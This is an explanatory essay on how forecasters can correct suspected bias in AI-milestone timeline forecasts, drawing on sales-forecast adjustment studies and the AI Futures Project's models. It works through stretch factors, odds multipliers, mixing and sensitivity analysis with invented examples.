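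An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details for the three manufacturers, whose staff adjusted between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, 39.6% | 20.2%, 17.6% | 34% |
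| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, 26.6% | 20.7%, 15.7% | 28% |

Upward adjustments slightly improved the typical forecast but made the average error much larger, because some of them were badly wrong. This is partly due to the measure, since a forecast can be several hundred per cent too high but never more than 100% too low. But the staff also raised forecasts nearly twice as far as they should have, typically taking them from about 10% too low to about 9% too high. Downward adjustments were close to the right size, taking forecasts from 14% too high to 2% too low.

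Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments. Staff expected too much from promotions and price cuts, and their colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged them. Adjustments at the manufacturers reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

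Larger adjustments did better than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes courage, so people make one only when they have good information, such as news of an unusual order. People seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. The OTexts textbook section *Judgmental adjustments* accordingly recommends adjusting only when the forecaster has important information that the statistical model lacks.

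When the retailer's staff adjusted forecasts upward, they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not expected sales. They called both numbers "forecasts". The adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, but that comparison treats the stock estimates as predictions of expected sales. Anyone scoring an AI forecast could make the same mistake by treating a cautious planning date as a median.

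*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is a later analysis that supports the main findings. Fildes and his colleagues combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. They found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the computer lacked. A procedure for removing bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them.

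### How far sales resemble AI milestones

An AI forecaster who changes a model's date because it feels wrong is in much the same position as a sales forecaster who raises the computer's number, since both can find a reason for almost any change. The sales staff learned the outcome within a month and still made these errors, so an AI forecaster who has to wait years has little reason to expect to do better.

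The finding about direction is harder to apply to AI timelines. "Upward" in the study means more sales, which pleased everyone in the meeting. It doesn't correspond to either an earlier or a later AI date. At most, the finding suggests being wary of whichever change would please the people around the forecaster. An earlier date might please the newsletter's readers.

The finding about the size of sales adjustments may not apply to AI timelines at all. A large sales adjustment was a sign of good information because managers would notice if it went wrong. Nobody will hold an AI forecaster to account next month for adding ten years, so a large correction may reflect only a strongly held theory. A company can also calculate a statistical correction from thousands of past errors, which isn't possible for a milestone that hasn't happened.

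### If most of the error is noise

Bias may be the smaller part of a forecaster's error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the parts of a forecast with coins. The probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and this improvement comes from information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

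Satopää and colleagues applied this division to a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as a country becoming a candidate for European Union membership. The organizers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The analysis focused on forecasts made thirty days before each outcome. Eliminating noise would have reduced the score by roughly 50%, eliminating bias by roughly 25%, and having perfect information by the remaining 25%.

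The organizers had taught some participants to avoid common biases. Among people working alone, this training improved the score by 6.2% through less noise and only 0.8% through less bias. Learning about biases therefore seems to make people more consistent without removing much of the bias. This is partly a matter of definition, because overconfidence counts as noise in the model. Working in teams did reduce bias, and the organizers had told team members to challenge each other's arguments.

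Noise may be a smaller share of the error in AI timelines than in the tournament, because forecasters who all misjudge the pace of AI progress share a bias that can last for years. Even within the tournament, reducing bias mattered more sixty days before the outcome than close to it. Most groups also gave too much probability to changes from the status quo. Forecasters' recent errors about AI have mostly been in the opposite direction, which weakens the case for using that finding to argue for later AI dates.

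For a single event, Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise "difficult, arguably impossible". With several comparisons, a forecaster can at least estimate how much of a gap to treat as bias. Let B be the variance of forecasters' biases, N the variance of the noise in one comparison, and n the number of independent comparisons. If bias and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate of the bias is the average gap multiplied by:

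B / (B + N/n)

If noise has twice the variance of bias, a forecaster should treat a third of a single gap as bias. With four independent comparisons, the share rises to two-thirds. The two-to-one ratio is an assumption loosely borrowed from the tournament, whose figures are parts of a score, not variances.

The forecaster's blind judgment of Naam's figures was a single comparison. Correcting for the whole gap lowered the forecast from 50% to 43%. Correcting for a third of the gap, on a log scale, divides the odds by only 1.1 and lowers the forecast from 50% to 48%. Small adjustments like this did little good in the sales study.

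Averaging several people's forecasts is a better remedy for noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

### Arguing about AI or about AI forecasters

Some AI forecasters would rather not correct for bias at all. In one forum discussion, a participant cited selection effects among safety researchers as a reason for later dates. Another agreed that selection pushes that community toward early dates, but thought that fear of sounding like a crackpot pushes everyone else toward late ones, and suspected that the late-leaning pressures were stronger overall. The second participant still preferred to study the evidence about AI instead of guessing which biases were strongest and how far to adjust for them.

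This policy prevents the kind of overcorrection that Wegener and Petty describe, but it doesn't prevent bias, because people can be biased while they study the evidence. A forecaster who follows it still needs checks such as deciding how much a result should count before seeing it.

*AI 2027* adjusts for factors outside its data. Its timeline model gave a 45% chance that, even without AI's help in research, time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In 2025, a forum writer who uses the name titotal objected that no data supported this adjustment.

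The earlier extrapolation assumed a constant doubling time of four months and reached a one-year horizon in mid-2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is mid-2028, about a year earlier.

titotal also objected to the group's use of judgment for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The group had estimated when AI would reach the top score instead of relying on a curve fitted to past scores. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, defended intuitive adjustments on top of calculations. On RE-Bench he had a solid reason, since a fitted curve could level off at half the score that existing reference solutions had already achieved. For faster-than-exponential growth he had only an argument, that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one day to ten.

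These adjustments add information that the forecaster thinks the data leave out, whereas a bias correction removes an error in the forecaster's own judgment. The sales study supports adding such information when it is reliable. The limit on RE-Bench scores is much more reliable than the argument about 1,000-year tasks.

The exchange also shows that a forecaster can use criticism that identifies particular faults. titotal had found, among others, a graph that misrepresented the model's typical results and an inconsistency between two parts of the model. Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 reward. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the group's median, then added that it might. Corrections to the model were one reason his dates moved later that year.

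Another participant accused the group more generally of tuning the model's many adjustable numbers to fit its intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but probably had to some extent. He also wondered whether his reluctance to add a warning to the forecast was motivated reasoning in favour of what he had already published. A forecaster can replace a faulty part of a model and run it again, but can't work out from these admissions how many months to add.

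### Which corrections to make

A forecaster should correct for a bias only if evidence beyond a story about motives supports both its direction and its size. That evidence can come from a set of past errors or a blind test repeated many times. If the evidence shows error but not its direction, the forecaster should widen the forecast. If there is no evidence of error, they should leave the forecast unchanged.

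Suspecting that a forecast is biased in one direction justifies a smaller correction than people tend to think. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that their median is two years too early and a 40% chance that it is two years too late. On average, the median is too early by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 years. Moving it about five months later, rather than two years, minimizes the expected squared error.

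The forecaster has four suspicions to consider. The last is about twelve older newsletter forecasts of when AI would be able to take over a particular job, such as answering customers' calls.

| Suspicion | Support for direction | Support for size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early dates help the newsletter | None, as dread of losing the programming job may push the other way | None | Leave the forecast alone |
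| Naam's figures got too little weight | One blind judgment | One gap, probably mostly noise | Repeat the test on other evidence |
| Different wordings gave medians from 3 to 5 years | None | The spread of the answers | Widen slightly |
| Forecasts about jobs came too early | Twelve past forecasts | Typical wait 1.35 times the forecast | Correct |

The table leaves out the newsletter's ten late predictions for 2026 because the stated 50% already assumes the faster trend those predictions missed. The forecasts about jobs are more like the milestone about programmers, and the forecaster has not yet allowed for their errors. AI can now do all twelve jobs, so the record includes the longest delays.

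If the correlation between these errors is 0.1, the twelve forecasts provide as much information as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.1), or 5.7, independent ones. If the variance of the noise is again twice that of the bias, the forecaster should treat 5.7/(5.7 + 2), or 74%, of the error as bias. Because the error is a multiple, they raise 1.35 to the power of 0.74, which gives a stretch factor of 1.25. The correction multiplies the waiting time by this factor.

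## Applying the correction to every date in the forecast

The stretch factor of 1.25 lengthens the invented forecaster's median wait from 4 years to 5, which moves the median date from the end of 2030 to the end of 2031. The dates for 20% (the end of 2027) and 80% (the end of 2042) have to change too, by amounts that depend on what the forecaster thinks went wrong.

### Why subtracting percentage points fails

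The simplest correction is to subtract the same number of percentage points from every probability. Subtracting 6.2 points lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from 20% to a plausible 13.8%, but it lowers the chance of arrival by the end of March 2027 from 4.6% to an impossible −1.6%. The corrected probability also never rises above 93.8%, so the forecaster has accidentally added a 6.2% chance that the milestone never arrives. In effect, the subtraction moves probability from the first four months of 2027 to "never" and leaves later periods unchanged, so the chance of arrival between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030 is still 30%.

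Correcting only the headline number can make the forecast inconsistent. The stated forecast gives 34% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2030. If the forecaster cuts the 2030 figure to 30% and leaves the rest alone, the milestone is more likely to have arrived by 2028 than by 2030, which is impossible.

### Four methods that keep the dates consistent

Four other methods keep every probability between 0% and 100% and never give a later date a lower probability than an earlier one. Their differences are easier to see with a correction larger than 1.25, so each example below lowers the chance by the end of 2027 from 20% to about 13.8%.

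**Multiply the odds.** The forecaster multiplies the odds at every date by the same number c:

new odds = c × old odds

With c = 0.64, odds of 1 to 4 become 0.16 to 1, or 13.8%. Even odds become 39%, and odds of 4 to 1 become 72%. The number c works like a Bayes factor. If the forecaster had given a report a factor of 3 when the right factor was 1.92, multiplying by 0.64 would correct the error.

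**Stretch the waiting time.** The forecaster finds the new probability for a date by looking up an earlier date on the old curve:

new probability within t years = old probability within t/s years

Here s is the stretch factor. With s = 1.5, the new chance of arrival by the end of 2030, four years away, is the old chance of arrival within two years and eight months, which is 40%. The new chance by the end of 2042 is 72%. Adding two years to every date would also keep the dates consistent, but it would rule out any arrival before 2029. Such a shift suits a known obstacle, such as a two-year ban, better than a general suspicion that the forecast is too early.

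**Scale the yearly chance of arrival.** The forecaster multiplies the chance of arrival in each short period, given that the milestone has not arrived yet, by a number k. This raises the probability of no arrival to the power k:

new chance of no arrival = (old chance of no arrival)^k

The formula uses a power because the chance of no arrival over several periods is the product of the chances of no arrival in each one. If the chance of arrival in a very short period is h, cutting it to kh changes the chance of no arrival in that period from 1 − h to 1 − kh, which is almost exactly (1 − h)^k. Multiplying these chances across all the periods gives the formula. With k = 2/3, the chance of no arrival by the end of 2030 rises from 50% to 63%, so the chance of arrival falls to 37%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2042 falls from 80% to 66%.

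**Mix with a second forecast.** The forecaster gives a weight w to another forecast and keeps the rest for their own:

new probability = (1 − w) × own probability + w × other probability

Suppose the second forecast gives 5%, 20% and 50% for the same three dates. With 41% of the weight on it, the mixture gives 38% by the end of 2030 and 68% by the end of 2042.

| By the end of | Stated | Odds × 0.64 | Wait × 1.5 | Yearly chance × 2/3 | 41% weight on second forecast |
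|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2030 | 50% | 39% | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| 2042 | 80% | 72% | 72% | 66% | 68% |
| Median date | end of 2030 | spring 2033 | end of 2032 | mid-2034 | end of 2033 |

### Why the results differ at late dates

All four methods agree about 2027, but their medians are up to a year and a half apart. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, stretching the wait by a factor of 1.5 and scaling the yearly chance to two-thirds would give identical results. But in the stated forecast, the yearly chance falls from 20% in 2027 to about 5% in 2042, because a milestone that still hasn't arrived by then is probably a hard one. Scaling cuts that 5% to 3.5%. Stretching also delays the fall in the yearly chance, so the chance for 2042 becomes two-thirds of the stated forecast's nearly 7% for 2037, or 4.6%.

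Multiplying the odds by 0.64 can raise the chance of no arrival by at most a factor of 1/0.64, or 1.56. It raises the chance of no arrival by the end of 2042 from 20% to 28%. Scaling the yearly chance raises it to 34%, and has no such limit because its effect grows with each further year without arrival. The mixture's probabilities for late dates depend on the second forecast, which is 15 percentage points below the stated one for 2027 and 30 points below it for 2042.

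Mixing is also the only one of the four that can allow for a milestone that never arrives. With the other three, the milestone is still certain to arrive eventually, as it is in the stated curve. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone is impossible, as Davidson did for AGI, can give 10% of the weight to a forecast of 0% for every date. That lowers the stated probabilities to 18%, 45% and 72%.

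### Choosing a method for the suspected error

Stretching the waiting time suits a suspected delay. The newsletter's error on the twelve jobs is already expressed as a multiple of that time. Todd also stretches when he reads company leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen, which multiplies the wait by between one and three. If a company head promises the milestone in two years, at the end of 2028, the same factors give a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032. The geometric middle of that range is a factor of about 1.7, which gives mid-2030. But the leaders' record covers short forecasts, and nobody has shown that the same range holds for promises about the next decade.

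A multiple also has less effect as the milestone gets closer. Multiplying a two-month wait by 1.5 adds only a month, which may be too little if a company needs three months to test any new system. Similarly, in a discussion of the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland said that two forecasts with medians of one day and ten days differ tenfold but have almost the same practical implications.

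Multiplying the odds suits an error that shows up in a record of probabilities. Suppose the newsletter has given even odds to a hundred unrelated events, and 39 of them happened. Odds of 39 to 61 are 0.64 to 1, so 0.64 is the natural correction for its next forecast of 50%. *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for recalibrating probabilities, uses a second number, g, as well:

new odds = c × (old odds)^g

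Values of g below 1 correct overconfidence by moving probabilities toward 50%. With c = 1 and g = 0.8, a 20% forecast becomes 25% and an 80% forecast becomes 75%. The software can also search for the most spread-out set of corrected predictions that still has at least a 95% probability of being well calibrated.

The gain from such corrections can be modest. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of how well AI systems forecast, cites a study where Platt scaling, an adjustment of this type, lowered the average squared error from 0.0999 to 0.0934 (6.5%). All these methods need predictions whose outcomes are known, which someone forecasting AI progress has only for short-range questions. A correction factor that fits forecasts about next quarter may not fit one about 2042.

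Scaling the yearly chance suits a milestone that depends on a discovery. A forecaster who uses Davidson's model and expects a third fewer trials in each future year than they had assumed should multiply each future year's chance by two-thirds.

Mixing forecasts is suitable when the forecaster doubts a whole model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made separate forecasts from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-up, and each author then chose weights for combining them.

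Halstead cut his model's probabilities from 70% to 60% for 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for 2035, and these cuts also look like a mixture. Giving 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a hypothetical forecast of 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2035 produces both almost exactly. Multiplying the odds by a single factor cannot, because the first cut needs a factor of 0.64 and the second about 0.44. Halstead did not describe his cuts this way, but he complained that the model was too confident, which is a good reason to mix.

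He also corrected only part of another forecast, for the time between the coding milestone and AI that matches top experts. He worried that the model leaves out bottlenecks in real research, which would mostly matter if this step was very short. According to the AI Futures Project, he therefore gave each simulated future a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the step. Futures in which it already took two years did not change.

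Doubt about a model tends to lengthen the late end of a forecast. In August, Lifland gave the coding milestone a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070, which are waits of about ten months, three and a half years and 44 years. The second wait is about four times the first, but the third is about 13 times the second. Stretching a symmetric forecast can't make it this lopsided, because stretching multiplies every wait by the same number.

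Averaging two people's forecasts gives too weak an answer when they have separate evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose they both start at 20%, and each learns of an independent result that multiplies the odds by 3. Each moves to 43%, so the average is also 43%, but someone who knew both results would multiply the odds by 9 and reach 69%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) explains that forecasters often correct for this by pushing the average toward 0% or 100%, but criticizes such corrections as ad hoc. Averaging makes more sense when the second forecast is included in case the first is wrong.

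### Turning a scenario's pace into a date

The AI Futures Project also stretches dates by comparing events with its *AI 2027* scenario. Its formula divides the time between the scenario's publication and an event in it by the pace of real progress:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

The group published the scenario in April 2025 (2025.25) and dates its coding milestone to 2027.0. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the wait of 1.75 years becomes 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, it becomes 2.92 years, which gives early 2028. The stretch factor is 1 divided by the pace, and it has to apply to the whole wait from the publication date. Stretching only the time remaining as of August 2026 would give early 2027, because it would ignore the delay that had already built up.

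*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) applied two separate corrections to the AI 2027 scenario's dates. It first estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, and at the slower pace that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. The first correction was based on progress in 2025 and the second on expected slowdowns in later years, so applying both did not count the same delay twice.

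The pace depends a lot on what the group averages. Averages over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. The group preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A pace of 58% puts the coding milestone in spring 2028, and a pace of 84% puts it in spring 2027. For METR's time horizons alone, the pace was 66% against the line in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and 104% against a corrected line. Naam, who uses work done inside AI companies, would put the pace far lower.

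The pace can also change. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had shown for five months later. A forecaster who had applied a constant 65% to that part of the scenario would have expected the speed-up much too late. Kokotajlo had given the conversion little weight in August, and it moved his median for the coding milestone only one month earlier.

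### When the direction is unknown

Overconfidence is one reason to widen a forecast without moving its median. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) reports asking people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer to a question about AI. One question was what share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone could have guaranteed a correct range by answering 0% to 100%, but the ranges people gave were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

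To widen a timeline forecast, the forecaster can treat the stretch factor itself as uncertain. Suppose its median is 1, and its log standard deviation is 0.7. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the right factor lies between a half and two. The widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

new width = √(1.647² + 0.7²) = 1.79

The median stays at the end of 2030. The chance of arrival by 2027 rises from 20% to about 22%, and the chance by 2042 falls from 80% to about 78%. These changes are small because the stated forecast was already very wide. If its log standard deviation had been 0.5, the same uncertainty would have raised the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 8% to 21%.

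Adding uncertainty therefore makes a very early arrival more likely, so it is a different correction from moving a forecast later. Lifland has made both corrections, and only the second gave him a later median. He explained in 2022 that he had roughly started from Cotra's report, added some uncertainty, and then moved his dates later because of possible shortages of training data and obstacles he hadn't thought of.

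One success seemed to support moving a model's dates later. The group's 2025 model gave December 2028 for an AI coder slightly stronger than the current coding milestone. Lifland said 2030 because the model might have mistakes he didn't know about, and by August 2026 he thought his own date looked better. He moved the new model's dates later for the same reason, but by less, since the group had tested it more. Three months later, the new model turned out to have badly underestimated how fast AI was speeding up research, which had made its dates too late.

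### Correcting the same error twice

A correction based on past errors already covers all their causes. The newsletter's forecasts about the twelve jobs may have been too early because it relied on developers' schedules, favored striking dates or overlooked ordinary obstacles. The factor of 1.25 allows for all of these. If the forecaster then applies another 1.25 for the planning fallacy, the total factor is 1.56 and the median moves to spring 2033, although the evidence supports moving it only to the end of 2031.

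Using two methods to adjust for the same suspected bias corrects for it twice. Stretching the wait by a factor of 1.5 lowers the chance by the end of 2030 from 50% to 40%. Multiplying the odds by 0.64 as well lowers it to 30%, although either method alone was meant to be the full correction.

A model's inputs can also already include a correction. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Kokotajlo used a factor of two, after weighing lower estimates from other sources and the possibility that employees exaggerate. In the group's simplest model, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months until AI makes programmers 20 times as fast. This takes 21 months from a factor of two, which gives May 2028, and about 13 months from a factor of four, which gives September 2027. A critic who moved the May 2028 date eight months later because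 company staff exaggerate would be repeating a correction Kokotajlo had largely made already.

### Recording each correction

The forecaster can prevent most of these mistakes by writing each correction on its own line, with the evidence for it and its effect on every date. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, it listed its four reasons separately. In the invented forecaster's log, each row starts from the result of the one above:

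| Suspected error | Evidence | Change | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated forecast) | | | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Answers depend on wording | Medians of 3, 5 and 5 years | Add uncertainty with a log standard deviation of 0.3 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Forecasts about jobs come too early | Twelve past forecasts | Stretch by 1.25 | 17% | 45% | 76% |
| Naam's figures got too little weight | One blind judgment | None until the forecaster repeats the test | 17% | 45% | 76% |

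The 0.3 is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the three medians, and it changes each probability by less than half a percentage point. Nearly all of the correction comes from the twelve past forecasts. If two rows name the same evidence, the forecaster should delete one. If a row turns out to be wrong, they can remove it and recalculate from the stated forecast, which is safer than undoing one correction in the final number.

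The log should also record the order of the corrections, because it sometimes changes the result. If the forecaster stretches their own forecast by 1.25 and then gives 41% of the weight to the slower forecast from the comparison, the chance by the end of 2030 is 35%. If they mix first, the stretch delays the second forecast as well, and the chance is 33%. The stretch should come first, because the record of the twelve jobs is about the newsletter's errors and gives no reason to correct anyone else's forecast.

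## Testing how much the result depends on the correction

The corrected forecast depends almost entirely on the stretch factor of 1.25. The forecaster can't yet check whether 1.25 is right, but can use sensitivity analysis, which means trying other values to see how much the forecast changes.

### Trying other stretch factors

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time. In the table below, only the stretch factor changes, and the stated curve keeps its width. A factor of 2/3 would be right if the stated forecast were biased toward late dates, as the newsletter's ten predictions for 2026 were.

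| Stretch factor | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2042 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 28% | 60% | 86% | late summer 2029 |
| 1 (stated forecast) | 20% | 50% | 80% | end of 2030 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 40% | 72% | end of 2032 |
| 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | end of 2034 |

The chance for the nearest date changes the most proportionally. The top row's chance is 2.7 times the bottom row's for the end of 2027, 1.8 times for 2030 and 1.3 times for 2042.

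The near end of the forecast moves least in years. Between the top and bottom rows, the date by which the milestone is 20% likely moves by only 16 months, while the median moves by more than five years. The date by which it is 80% likely moves by 21 years, but few people plan around that date. The first column of probabilities is therefore the relevant one for someone preparing for an arrival in 2027, and the last column is the relevant one for someone choosing a career by the median.

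### The correction that would change a decision

Whether these differences matter depends on what the forecaster will do with the forecast. Suppose the programmer can take a $3,000 evening course in another trade in early 2027. They estimate that it would save them $20,000 in lost income if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. The course is worth taking if the chance of arrival by then is at least 3,000/20,000, or 15%. It is therefore worth taking at the stated 20%, but not if a stretch factor of 1.5 lowers the chance to 14%.

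The break-even correction is the one at which the decision flips. To find it, the forecaster looks up when the stated curve reaches 15%, which is after 0.73 years, in late September 2027. The correction has to delay that point to the end of the year:

break-even factor = 1 year / 0.73 years ≈ 1.4

A forecaster who prefers to multiply the odds can find the break-even point the same way. The stated odds are 1 to 4, and a probability of 15% is odds of 3 to 17, so the break-even multiplier is about 0.71.

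The forecaster now only has to judge whether the evidence supports a stretch factor above 1.4. The twelve jobs took 1.35 times as long as the newsletter had forecast. Even if all of that error were bias, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 16%, and the course would still be worth taking.

The right factor could still be larger than the record suggests. Suppose the noise in a single forecast has a log standard deviation of 0.5, so a wait is typically wrong by a factor of up to about 1.65 in either direction. The variance of the noise is then 0.25, and the variance of the bias, which the forecaster assumed to be half as large, is 0.125. The record justified treating 74% of the error as bias, and the other 26% measures the uncertainty that remains:

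0.26 × 0.125 = 0.0325, a standard deviation of 0.18

The logarithms of 1.25 and 1.4 are about 0.22 and 0.34. Dividing the first by the second puts the break-even factor about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the best estimate, so there is roughly a one in four chance that the right factor is larger than the break-even factor.

That is no reason to skip the course, because the decision depends on the chance of arrival averaged over all the possible factors, which is still 17%. Mistakes near the break-even point also cost little. On average, the course gains the programmer about $360 if the right factor is 1.25 and loses about $160 if it is 1.5, so a week spent refining the factor would cost more than it could save.

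Some decisions stay the same under any plausible correction. The programmer could lock their savings away until 2031 and earn an extra $500 in interest, but would then have to borrow at a cost of $10,000 if the milestone arrived by the end of 2030. Keeping the money accessible is the better choice if the milestone has at least a 5% chance of arriving by then. The stated curve reaches 5% after about three months. Reversing the decision would take a stretch factor of 15, which puts the median sixty years away. Nothing in the newsletter's record supports a correction of that size, and even the late-leaning starting estimate gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

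Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction for governments. They think investment in innovation should continue whatever officials believe about timelines, while other plans need explicit triggers for reassessment. In one of their examples, officials who had assumed a long timeline would need to revise their assumptions if an AI completed several-week software projects on its own.

### Changing several assumptions together

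Testing one assumption at a time can miss a combination that reverses the decision. The corrected forecast gives a 16.8% probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027. Raising the stretch factor from 1.25 to 1.35 lowers this to 15.7%. Keeping the factor at 1.25 but allowing a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives lowers it to 15.1%. The course is still worth taking after either change alone, but not after both, which together lower the probability to 14.1%.

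In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduces the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Project's model to eight. He then sets one input at a time to a series of values while drawing the others at random. Two inputs delay the forecast date most. The first is how quickly improvements to AI software become harder to find, and even a high value gives 2034. The second is how much better AI must become to automate more of the research. It can delay the date to 2036 only near the slow end of its range, where AI needs a more than 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from automating 50% of the tasks to 73%. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires slow values for both inputs.

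Three values for each of 33 inputs make more than five million billion combinations, which is too many to try, so modellers draw combinations at random. The results then depend on which inputs they assume are correlated. Kwa drew nearly all of his inputs independently. If software that is hard to improve also tends to be slow to automate research, his simulations understate how likely that combination is. The AI Futures Project built some correlations into its model, but those are judgements too.

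### A range of priors

The same kind of test works on the prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The forecaster chooses a set of priors that reasonable people might hold, updates each on the evidence, and reports the lowest and highest answers.

The two starting estimates for the end of 2030, 10% and 40%, can serve as the ends of such a class. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 moves them to 25% and 67%, while evidence with a factor of 30 would move them to 77% and 95%. The second range is narrower because strong evidence brings different starting estimates closer together.

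The main difficulty is that a wide enough class of priors allows almost any answer. If the class includes every prior from 0.1% to 99.9%, a Bayes factor of 3 gives posteriors from 0.3% to 99.97%, and the forecaster has learned nothing useful.

Requiring each prior to match the forecaster's stated numbers does not settle the result, because many different curves give a 20% chance by the end of 2027. Suppose June 2027 ends without the milestone. A curve with the whole 20% in the first half of the year then gives no chance of arrival in the second half, while a curve with all of it in the second half gives 20%. The smooth curve used here gives 11%. All three match the stated forecast, so the answer depends on the choice of curve, which the forecaster may hardly have thought about.

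Tightening the class of models has a drawback too. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes learning and robustness as "to some degree, antagonistic". If every model in the class must give the observed data about the same probability, the answers stay close together, but the data can't be used to tell the models apart. For example, a forecaster who starts at 50% and allows only Bayes factors between 0.9 and 1.1 will end between 47% and 52%, whatever the evidence is. Allowing factors between 1/10 and 10 lets the forecaster learn a lot, but the result may be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

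A range of answers is therefore informative only if the forecaster says which priors it covers and why. One reasonable rule is to include only priors that someone has supported with an argument. The forecaster can also start from a decision and work out which priors would change it. After evidence with a factor of 3, a person would lock the savings away only if their prior for 2030 had been below 1.7%. Davidson's central assumption gives 1.1%, but for a much harder milestone and without counting anything AI has achieved. Someone who thinks that figure applies to programmers should lock the savings away, and no argument about the newsletter's bias would settle their disagreement with someone whose prior is above 1.7%.

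### Two judgement calls in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has the same problem. Its original version extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Nobody can measure that length yet, and nobody knows whether the horizon will start growing faster before then, so the forecasters have to judge both.

Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or six months at four months per doubling. At the end of 2025, Lifland estimated the required horizon at about 130 years. The table applies these three requirements to the earlier extrapolation, which started from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in May 2026. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

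| Required horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 9.4 | mid-2029 | mid-2028 |
| 3 work-years | 11.0 | early 2030 | summer 2028 |
| 130 work-years | 16.4 | autumn 2031 | early 2029 |

The two judgements interact strongly. Starting from the top row with constant doublings, faster growth alone makes the date 12 months earlier, and the stricter requirement alone makes it 28 months later. Making both changes moves the date about five months earlier, although adding their separate effects would give a 16-month delay. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, so no requirement could push the date past September 2029.

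In the full model, the growth assumption can move the date much further. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Kokotajlo writes that switching to steady exponential growth delayed his date for the coding milestone by five years, to 2034. Steady growth with the faster doubling time seen in recent data, about four months, gave 2030. He doubted that he should keep the other inputs fixed, because a horizon that grows steadily would have to mean something different, and the required length might then change too. Tests that change one input at a time generally have this weakness, since changing one belief can be a reason to change another.

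Kwa found that changing the growth input alone could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this input precisely, so he left them out of his own model. In an example from the comments under the December post, the milestone arrives in January 2040 if each doubling is only 1% easier than the last. Keeping that input at its original value and raising the current doubling time to nine and a half months gives almost the same date. So two forecasters could agree on 2040 for different reasons, and the same new evidence about doubling times would affect their forecasts differently.

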